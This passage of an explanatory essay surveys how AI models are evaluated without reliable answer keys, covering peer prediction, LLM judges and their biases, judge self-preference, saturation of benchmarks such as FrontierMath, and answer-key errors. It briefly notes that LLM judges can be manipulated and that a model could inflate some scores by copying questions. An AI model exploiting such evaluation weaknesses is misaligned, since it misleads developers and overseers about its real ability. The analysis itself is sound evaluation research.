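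Suppose the model repeats its answer on the first attempt when asked the same question again, but gives that answer to other questions only on the fifth attempt. Its score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 nats. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, because both counts are 1. A model that ignores the question and answers at random scores 0 on average. Robertson proves that the average score equals the mutual information between the question and the answer.

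This removes the limit set by a weak peer. If the question is which side the coin landed on, the 95% model scores 0.495 nats on average. Using a second run of the model as a peer would yield only 0.379 nats, because the second run makes its own errors.

A second model or program, the critic, decides which answers count as the same, for instance by comparing only final results. With m different answers, the procedure needs at most 1 + 2m runs on average, or nine for a question with four options. Free-text answers can take far more runs unless the critic groups them into a few types. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent and that the model doesn't adapt to earlier ones. Robertson doesn't test the procedure on language models.

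The method's main limitation is that it rewards information about the question, which isn't the same as correctness. A model that always answers 3 to the rolling-circle problem scores as well as one that always answers 4, if the two answers are equally rare among answers to other questions. A model that only copied the question would get the maximum score, unless the critic considered only the final answer.

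Such consistent errors are common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which 53 students put questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, that answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% compared with 82% agreement between runs) but no more accurate, so a score that rewards repeatable answers would probably have ranked it higher without justification. These are 2025 models, and later ones make fewer errors on such questions, but their remaining errors may be just as consistent.

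Consistency checks, such as the chess test by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, ask different but related questions instead of repeating one, so they can catch some errors that a model makes every time. A model that divides the radii will answer 3 to the rolling-circle problem in every run. If it is asked about a circle rolling around a single point, it might answer correctly that the circle turns once, although dividing the radii gives zero. This contradiction exposes the faulty rule even if nobody knows the answer to the original problem. But if the model applies its rule to the second question as well, the check finds nothing. Failing a check therefore proves that something is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that the model is right.

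Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies mutual prediction within a single model. It searches for a set of labels, such as true or false for each of many answers, that the model can predict well from one another and that don't contradict each other. For example, two different results for the same problem can't both be true. The method needs neither peers nor an answer key. But if the model applies a mistaken rule everywhere, the resulting answers are coherent too, so the search may label them all as true. Qiu and colleagues list the method's connection to peer prediction as a subject for future work.

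The table compares how these methods respond to three kinds of error.

| Method | Error that varies between runs | Error the model repeats but its peers don't share | Error the model repeats and its peers share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Can raise the score |
| Robertson's replication | Lowers the score | Counts like a correct answer | Counts like a correct answer |
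| Consistency checks and Internal Coherence Maximization | Can expose it | Can expose it if it contradicts another answer | Can expose it if it contradicts another answer |
| Spot checks | Expose it where the answer is known | Expose it where the answer is known | Expose it where the answer is known |

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for cases where all models agree on one wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect. If the error is also coherent, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the models. For the rolling circle, it is enough to roll one coin around another of the same size. The coin turns twice, whereas dividing the radii gives one turn.

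## How far can a judge model go when it is no better than the model it judges?

An LLM judge can make the same mistakes as the models it grades, so its reliability depends on how much outside evidence it gets. Some judges are given an answer key, some a human-written rubric, and some only the question and the answer. In the rolling-circle problem, a judge with the key only has to match "the circle turns four times" to 4. With a rubric, it might have to check whether the solution mentions that the small circle's centre travels 8π. With neither, it has to identify the tempting answer, 3, as wrong, which takes about as much skill as solving the problem.

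A judge that is weaker than the model it evaluates can still match answers to a key. Without a key or rubric, it is likely to fail on the hard questions where its verdict matters most.

### Grading with a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how much a rubric can help. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians, and 48,562 criteria in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*).

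GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides the sum by the total of all positive points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that a negative result counts as zero. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and one worth −8 for harmful advice. An answer that meets the first two scores 12/15, or 80%. If it also contains the harmful advice, it scores 4/15, or 27%.

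Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 3,000 graded examples. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader recognises the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. The model is about as good a grader as another physician, but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when the criterion is written down.

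GPT-4.1 was also one of the models under evaluation. It and OpenAI's o3 outscored physicians who answered without AI help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A grader no better than the best models could still grade their answers because the rubric contained much of the medical knowledge needed.

However, the rubric covers only what its writers anticipated. It doesn't penalize a dangerous error that no criterion mentions, or reward a better treatment than the physicians had in mind. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing medical benchmark, also objects that the physicians weighted the criteria without explaining why some matter more than others. Long answers may also have an advantage because they can cover more criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes how a later version, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for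 length.

Without a rubric, a judge model evaluates answers by its own standards. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for these errors.

### Why an accurate judge can rank models backwards

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches its own. It marks 95 of A's answers as correct, because A and the judge both got 80 questions right and the same 15 wrong. It marks only 85 of B's answers as correct, so it ranks A above B even though B got 10 more questions right.

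Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge always reverses the models' ranking on yes-or-no questions if every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge answers correctly. Real models miss some of those questions. When Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, judged the ten best models on that test, it mixed up their order but did not fully reverse it.

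A judge that agrees with the truth on most answers can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees on 85% of a model's answers, it may overstate or understate that model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. If it overstates one model and understates another, it can rank the worse model higher even when their true accuracies differ by almost 30 points. Leading models usually differ by a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that agreement would therefore have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order on its own.

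### Correcting the judge with a few true labels

An evaluator can measure the judge's error instead of assuming that it is small. The judge grades a large number of answers, and specialists establish the truth for a small random sample of them. The estimate is then

accuracy = judge's average on the large set + average of (true score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of the answers in the large set. In the sample it accepts 84%, but the specialists find that 90% are correct. The judge is 6 points too strict, so the corrected estimate is 91%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is unbiased, meaning it is right on average whatever errors the judge makes. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, so a bad judge doesn't make the estimate worse.

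Dorner and colleagues asked how many true labels such a correction can save. Their main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. With such a judge, no unbiased method that uses a random sample can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. An evaluator who needs 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge grades millions of answers. If each label takes half an hour of a specialist's time, at the earlier price of $50, the labeling cost falls from $50,000 to $25,000 at best.

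To see why, suppose a model and its judge are both 90% accurate. Of 1,000 answers, the model gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The judge grades 90% of each group correctly, so it rejects 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones. When the judge rejects an answer, the mistake is as likely to be the judge's as the model's. Finding out which requires true labels.

The exact limit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

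labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 under the theorem's assumption, which gives the factor of two. The next table applies the formula to a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. Each of the four judges grades 90% of the model's answers correctly.

| What the judge does | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
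| Rejects every wrong answer and 11% of right ones | about 560 |
| Grades 90% of right and 90% of wrong answers correctly | about 610 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects 6% of right ones | about 800 |
| Accepts every answer | 1,000 |

The judge in the third row makes the same number of errors in each direction, so its average is exactly right. It still saves fewer labels than the two stricter judges, because the evaluator doesn't know that the errors cancel and has to use labels to check. The judge that accepts everything is useless despite its 90% agreement. Agreement rates, which researchers often cite in favour of LLM judges, therefore don't show how many labels a judge will save.

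The saving approaches one half only if the judge catches every wrong answer and both the judge and the model are nearly perfect. The limit also applies to any other cheap substitute for the truth, including lay raters who are less accurate than the model.

A judge much better than the model can save far more labels. If it graded 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones correctly, the evaluator in the example would need only about 100 labels. But nobody has such a judge for a new model that surpasses all others, unless checking its answers is easier than producing them.

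### Smaller savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues used existing test data to calculate the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of labels needed. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama-2 7B, and it was often much lower. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six models, it was always below two, though close in some cases. Even when the judge was stronger than the model it judged, the factor often stayed below two. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the strongest model they tried reduced the number of labels needed by less than half when it judged the weakest.

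Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With Llama-3.1 405B as the judge, the factor was slightly above two for Llama-3 70B, which was 5% less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. Earlier studies of prediction-powered inference found that it rarely did more than the equivalent of adding 50% more labels. With a 50% gain, an evaluator needs about 670 labels instead of 1,000.

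These models are old, and today's judges are much better. But the models that evaluators most want to test have also improved, and the theorem depends only on how a judge compares with the model it judges.

### Does the limit apply to peer prediction?

The theorem concerns unbiased estimates of a model's accuracy. Peer prediction ranks models without estimating their accuracy, so the theorem doesn't directly limit it. The same is true of an LLM judge used only to rank models. With enough labels, unbiased estimates put models in the right order, but rankings made without them have no such guarantee. A peer prediction ranking can stay wrong however many questions the evaluator uses, for example when the peers share too many mistakes.

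The limit matters again when an evaluator needs an absolute figure, such as for a release threshold. Peer prediction scores could then replace the judge's verdicts in the correction. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the best correlation with correctness was 0.195 for peer prediction scores and 0.238 for LLM judges. If these correlations also held among the answers of one model, both methods would reduce the number of labels needed only slightly, from 1,000 to about 960 with peer prediction and about 940 with the judge.

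### When checking is easier than answering

The theorem doesn't apply if a judge can recognise right answers more reliably than the model can produce them. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "generator-verifier gap". Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of equations, and a weaker judge can correctly check 95% of the solutions by substituting them into the equations. By the formula above, the evaluator needs about 200 labels instead of 1,000.

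Only testing can show how often checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking is often easier for equations, but hardly so for the economics report. It can even be harder, as in the early test where GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to problems it could solve.

The theorem doesn't apply to very hard benchmarks because its assumption can't hold. The best model on GDP.pdf passes about a third of the tasks, so any judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time is right more often than the model. This alone doesn't make the judge useful, since a judge that rejected every answer would be right about two-thirds of the time but save no labels.

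Another way around the theorem is to accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate along with how often the judge flags real failures and how often it raises false alarms. The method uses the labelled sample to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 real failures, for example, the method assumes that its true detection rate is between about 67% and 87%. It then looks for the failure rate that best fits all the data within these ranges.

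This method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that first groups the answers by the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative. Squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these reductions are equivalent to having up to roughly 10% and 40% more labels. They were largest when labels were scarce, which is useful to an evaluator with a small budget, but the evaluator still needs some true labels.

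### Ranking models without any labels

Vossler and colleagues studied what evaluators can learn from a judge's verdicts without any true labels. With only two grades, right and wrong, even a weak judge can rank models correctly if it makes errors at the same rates for all of them. For example, a judge that accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would accept 67% of the answers from a model with 90% accuracy and 64% from a model with 80% accuracy. Both figures are well below the models' true accuracy, but their order is correct.

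Dorner and colleagues found the same in a simulation on MMLU. A judge that was only 60% accurate but made its errors at random ranked the models almost perfectly, whereas Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, put them in the wrong order. In the earlier example, the judge reverses the order of models A and B because it rejects 6% of A's right answers but 16% of B's. It rejects more of B's because B is right more often where the judge is wrong.

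With three or more grades, equal error rates aren't enough. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Poor (1 point) | Fair (2 points) | Good (3 points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, judge's grades | 30 | 20 | 50 | 2.20 |
| Model B, judge's grades | 14 | 56 | 30 | 2.16 |
| Model A, if the judge marks a fifth of fair answers as poor | 25 | 25 | 50 | 2.25 |
| Model B, if the judge marks a fifth of fair answers as poor | 0 | 70 | 30 | 2.30 |

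With the same grades, model A is better if the judge is always right, but model B is better if the judge is too strict with fair answers. Collecting more grades from this judge therefore can't show which model is better. The evaluator needs some true labels or other knowledge about the judge, or a difference so large that any plausible judge would rank the models in the same order.

This is a reason to use yes-or-no criteria like HealthBench's rather than ask an unaided judge for a score from 1 to 10. Such criteria don't guarantee a correct ranking, because that also requires the judge to treat all models alike.

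### Judges that favour their own family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges treat models alike. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers in 9,312 trials. No model judged its own answers, but some judged answers from a smaller or larger model in the same family.

Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour models from their own family by comparing the support that the same answers received from different judges. Simply comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with its support for other answers made it look heavily biased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. The advantage from a judge in the same family ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7, while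 the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard was only 1.1.

Familiarity seems to explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They assigned about twice as much probability per token to such text, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the measured preference shrank by 61%. Peer prediction also uses a model's probabilities, but the subtraction in its score should cancel much of the effect of familiarity.

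A judge model that gets a hard question wrong will naturally prefer its own wrong answer, even if it has no bias towards its own output, because it also judges that answer to be correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess over this baseline as self-preference. Self-preference and errors on hard questions both distort a ranking. An evaluator can avoid the first by changing the judge, but another judge of the same strength may find the question just as hard.

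A panel of judges from several companies reduces favouritism but not the biases that its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example from a study in which models and people rated the behaviour of other models. The LLM judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The LLM judges' ratings also matched the models' questionnaire answers about themselves, whereas human ratings of the same responses didn't.

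Answer order caused an even larger problem in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues. When they swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time. Evaluators who use both orders and count a contradiction as a tie lose more than half of the verdicts from judges like these.

People can exploit such weaknesses deliberately. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that LLM judges have significant vulnerabilities to manipulation. A high score from a judge is therefore weaker evidence when the developer has a reason to seek one.

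### Judges that age

Some evaluators train a small model to judge, which can make it as good at judging as a much larger general model. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges perform when the models they evaluate improve. They trained three judges on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, then had these judges pick the correct answer from pairs written by newer models, which solved 42–50%.

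The old judges were less accurate on newer models' answers in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. Part of the drop could be because stronger models' errors are harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers did better on them than the old judges in every case, by up to 7.6 points, so outdated training data also contributed. The new judges lost little accuracy on the older models' answers, so an evaluator can usually replace an old judge without keeping it for older models.

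In all but one case, the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. The largest drop was 10.2 points. A judge trained on last year's test set may therefore be less accurate on this year's than its earlier results suggest. Retraining it requires questions with known answers, because the training data must show which answer in each pair is correct.

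## Do human-written test sets become the bottleneck?

Retraining a judge, correcting its verdicts and choosing an expert for peer prediction all require questions with known answers. People write most of these questions, and they have to write harder ones to test each new generation of models. Whether they can keep up depends on how long a set of questions stays useful, how many errors it contains and how much it costs to replace.

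### How FrontierMath Tier 4 ran out

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4, the research-level part, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems. Nearly all are unpublished. A program can check the answers, which are often whole numbers or formulas.

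That month, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score, 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). Later OpenAI models solved more, with GPT-5 Pro at 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), GPT-5.2 Pro at 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro at 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88% on a corrected version, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by the marketing agency Digital Applied.

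In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The corrected version has 43 problems, two of them public, so this probably means 40 of the 41 private ones. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI. Tier 4 had lasted 14 months when Epoch AI declared it saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

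OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems that were private in the original version, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Early results don't suggest that this access explains the rising scores, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. These results don't show whether access contributed to the later rise from 38% to 98%, but Claude Fable 5 is made by Anthropic, which had no such access.

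A physics test became too easy even faster. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, and a colleague collected 50 small, unpublished research results for TheoPhysEval, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day to derive. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results from September. GPT-6 Astra, using the web and other tools, then solved 49 of the full set of 50 before the test's official release. Raju does not plan to write another set. He thinks the contributors have already supplied the hardest problems they could, and that well-defined calculations that people can do have reached their limit as a test.

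Some human-written tests are still far from their ceiling. Astra scores only 33.2% on GDP.pdf, the benchmark of professional tasks on long documents. The shortage of hard tests is worst for questions with short, definite answers, which are also the easiest to grade.

### Errors in the answer key

A few errors in a test's answer key hardly matter when models solve 5% of the test, but they may account for many of the apparent failures once models solve 95%.

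In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It thought most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them. On 12 June it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Expert mathematicians had already vetted every problem, so AI systems helped to find errors that the experts had missed.

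An error in a test question can take more work to repair than an error in the grading program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one of each from January 2026. Epoch AI fixed the faulty grader and regraded the answers it already had. For the faulty question, it had to run the models again, and did so only for those that had scored above 10%.

Errors can also make a test look harder than it is. Before the correction, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated a ceiling on model scores from repeated runs. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, so running the models more often seemed to yield little. The remaining problems may have been too hard, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, because correct answers would be marked wrong every time.

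GPT-6 Astra initially scored almost 90% on the physics test. When Raju's team gave it the human answers to find out where it had gone wrong, it found subtle mistakes in some of them. After checking, the team raised its score to 98%. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that one of the flawed answers was his. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day.

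Rechecking only the answers on which the model and the key disagree is a useful way to find errors, but it can only raise the model's score. It misses questions where both made the same mistake. A fair correction would also involve rechecking a random sample of the answers marked right.

Mistakes that a model shares with the answer key can do more damage than you would expect from the number of errors. For example, suppose the key to a 100-question test is wrong on 5 questions. Model A answers 96 questions correctly and model B answers 99, with B's one error on a question where the key is right. The table shows how the scores depend on how often A gives the same wrong answer as the key.

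| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a perfect key | 96 | 99 |
| Flawed key, A repeats none of its mistakes | 91 | 94 |
| Flawed key, A repeats two of its mistakes | 95 | 94 |
| Flawed key, A repeats four of its mistakes | 99 | 94 |

In the second row, B is still three points ahead, but it seems to make two-thirds as many errors as A when it actually makes a quarter as many. If A repeats two of the key's mistakes, the ranking reverses. This could happen on trick questions like the rolling-circle problem. A perfect model would score 95 on this test, so any higher score means the model repeated some of the key's mistakes.

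The FrontierMath errors seem to have been mostly of the milder kind, since Digital Applied found that scores rose across the board after the correction while the ranking stayed broadly the same. That was before the leading scores came so close to 100%. Even with a perfect answer key, distinguishing 96% from 99% by the earlier standard of two standard errors takes about 215 questions, if the models' errors are independent. Tier 4 has 41 private questions, so it would be too small for this.

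### What hard questions cost

At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, paying a specialist to solve the 50 physics problems once, at $800 and one day per problem, would cost about $40,000. GPT-6 Astra's attempt at all 50 reportedly cost about $116. To catch errors before release, a second physicist would have to solve each problem independently, which would double the human cost. If FrontierMath problems take five hours each on average, solving all 338 a second time would take 1,690 hours and cost $169,000.

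Large AI companies can easily afford such sums. It is harder to find people who have suitable problems and are willing to give them up. TheoPhysEval involved 35 researchers, who either gave up publishing a result elsewhere or did a small study for the test. A result can serve this purpose only once, because models may learn the answer after it appears online.

Some evaluations also depend on how long a task takes a person. METR, a research organisation, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time skilled people need, so someone has to be timed doing the tasks. Timing three people on each of 20 week-long tasks would take 2,400 hours and cost $240,000. If models become able to handle tasks twice as long, timing the same number of tasks will cost twice as much and take twice as long. Asking specialists to estimate the times would be much cheaper, but a wrong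 estimate would distort the measurement just as a wrong answer key would.

### Proofs that a program can check

If a program can verify an answer from scratch, nobody has to know the answer in advance. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, makes this possible in mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so a mathematician doesn't have to read the proof to know that it is valid.

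*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. From the 652 that were still open, Bloom chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult. These became 68 conjectures, and a model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

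One of the problems concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set has a smaller maximum. In 1931, Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, there is such a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The Lean kernel could confirm this result even though no answer key could have contained it.

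The disproof cost $405, so it didn't count towards the benchmark score. Within the budget, Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five.

Lean's kernel checks the proof, but people still have to make sure that the Lean statement means what the original problem means. Contributors to an open library had already translated 50 of the conjectures. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the team are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. One problem on Bloom's website used the word "density" without defining it precisely. In an earlier project, an AI system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another. A third reading is still open.

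Lean also excludes much of mathematics and almost everything outside it. A problem qualifies only if existing Lean definitions, or short additions to them, can express it. Even then, a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on distances between points, its proof in ordinary mathematical language took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. Low scores on this benchmark may therefore understate what a model can do. Proofs in ordinary language avoid this problem, but experts have to read them.

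### Unsolved problems run out too

The solution to an unsolved problem can't leak into training data until someone finds it, but that protection may not last long at the present pace. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, about two months after the benchmark appeared. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

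Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. But the problems solved first are probably the easier ones, so most models may score zero on the smaller, harder set that remains. Four of the five models in the first test of *FrontierMath Erdős* already scored zero, so the benchmark couldn't rank those four. At about the same time, Tier 4 had become too easy for the best model.

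Failure on an unsolved problem is also hard to interpret. The model may be too weak, the budget may be too small, or Lean's axioms may not settle the question. The additional attempts show how much luck is involved. Astra proved one conjecture in only one out of three attempts and another in four out of four.

Writing new problems would be slow, but choosing from existing ones is less work. Bloom's website still had hundreds of open problems that he didn't select, and other lists are longer. OEIS Open, a similar benchmark, has 492 conjectures about number sequences, which an AI system translated into Lean, though Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the conjectures' mathematical significance is uncertain. Open questions are therefore plentiful, but deciding which ones are worth solving takes expertise. Bloom calls his selection very personal. Seven of his problems concern the same kind of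 set, a favourite subject of his, and a single new idea might conceivably solve all seven.

### Checking programs, events and generated tasks

A program can also check some answers that aren't proofs, such as a graph that must have certain properties. Two earlier benchmarks of unsolved problems, HorizonMath and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, rely on such checks. This method only works when the answer is an object of this kind, and most open problems ask for a general proof.

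Someone also has to write the checking program, which can be as faulty as an answer key. *Open Problems* needs a separate program for each of its 50 problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs for them would have missed too many correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect model could not score 100%.

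Evaluators can score forecasts without an answer key or a proof, because events supply the answer. They can ask a model whether the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates by a certain date, then score its stated probabilities with the logarithmic rule. Nobody can leak the answer beforehand. People, or a program they trust, must still write questions with clear outcomes and decide doubtful cases. This method extends to economics and politics, but it tests only claims about events whose outcomes will be known soon enough.

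Testing models on forecasts also takes many questions. Suppose the true chance of every event is 70%. A model that always says 70% beats one that always says 60% by an average of only 0.022 nats per event, so it takes about 350 independent events to tell the two apart. If the events are three months away, a developer with a three-month release cycle gets the result when the next version is due.

Generated tasks give faster results. A program can pick random whole numbers, build a polynomial with those roots, ask a model to find them and check the answers by substitution. It can produce a million such questions at almost no cost, and no model can have memorised them all. Similar programs can plant a bug in working software and run tests to see whether a model has fixed it.

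However, a person has to design the template, and all the questions from one template test much the same skill. A program could keep varying the radii in the rolling-circle problem, but a model that knows to add one to the ratio of the radii will get every question right. And if the person who writes the template believes the answer is just the ratio, every answer key the template generates will be wrong. Generated tasks can't replace human questions for the economics report, because no program can check whether its argument is sound.

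### Could models write the questions?

Peer prediction doesn't need an answer key, so it should benefit most from a new source of questions. But Qiu and colleagues drew all their questions from test sets that people had assembled. Besides MATH and MMLU, they used MMLU-Pro, ARC, OpenBookQA and parts of two reading comprehension tests, RACE and MCTest. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. All the questions came with a way to check the answer, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on questions that nobody can answer yet.

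A wrong answer key wouldn't change a peer prediction score, which is an advantage over ordinary tests. But an ambiguous question could raise the scores of models that misread it in the same way. Without keys, evaluators also lose one sign of a faulty question, which is that strong models repeatedly contradict its key.

A model could write thousands of questions for a few dollars, and it wouldn't have to know the answers, which helps because a question its writer can answer is probably too easy for a stronger model. But the questions might favour models from the writer's own family, for example by covering mostly subjects those models know well. An evaluator could have several companies' models write equal shares and check whether each family does better on its own questions.

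Selecting useful questions is harder. Questions that all participants answer alike can't distinguish between them, so an evaluator would want to keep the ones they disagree on. Models disagree on hard questions, but also on badly worded ones, so this filter would increase the share of faulty questions. Another model can help remove them only to the extent that it understands the questions. In the FrontierMath review, AI systems flagged many real errors in problems at the limit of their abilities, which is encouraging, but people then checked the flags.

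Adamczewski and Bloom also note that solving problems is a different skill from finding good ones, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part. But evaluation only requires clear questions that represent the work the model will do, not profound ones. Models may well be able to write these while people decide which subjects to cover and inspect a sample. If specialists spent half an hour on each of 200 questions and found ten faulty ones, the evaluator could estimate that roughly 2–8% of the whole set is faulty. The inspection would take 100 hours and cost $10,000, whether the set had a thousand questions or a million.

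## Do human raters become the bottleneck?

Even if models write the questions, somebody still has to judge the answers. Human raters can become the bottleneck if there are too few qualified hours for the number of answers, or if raters can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Higher pay helps with a shortage of hours, but not when raters lack the skill to find the mistake in a proof.

### Too few readers for 722 manuscripts

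In October 2026, mathematicians had far more AI-written work to check than they could read. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

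Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, which a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. If the higher figure also holds for the families, a person has to read the arguments for about 215 of them. At an assumed 80 hours each, that would take about 17,000 hours. The true figure could be much higher, since major results usually need months or years of review.

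Only specialists in the right field can do this reading. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Poor writing also slows the reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

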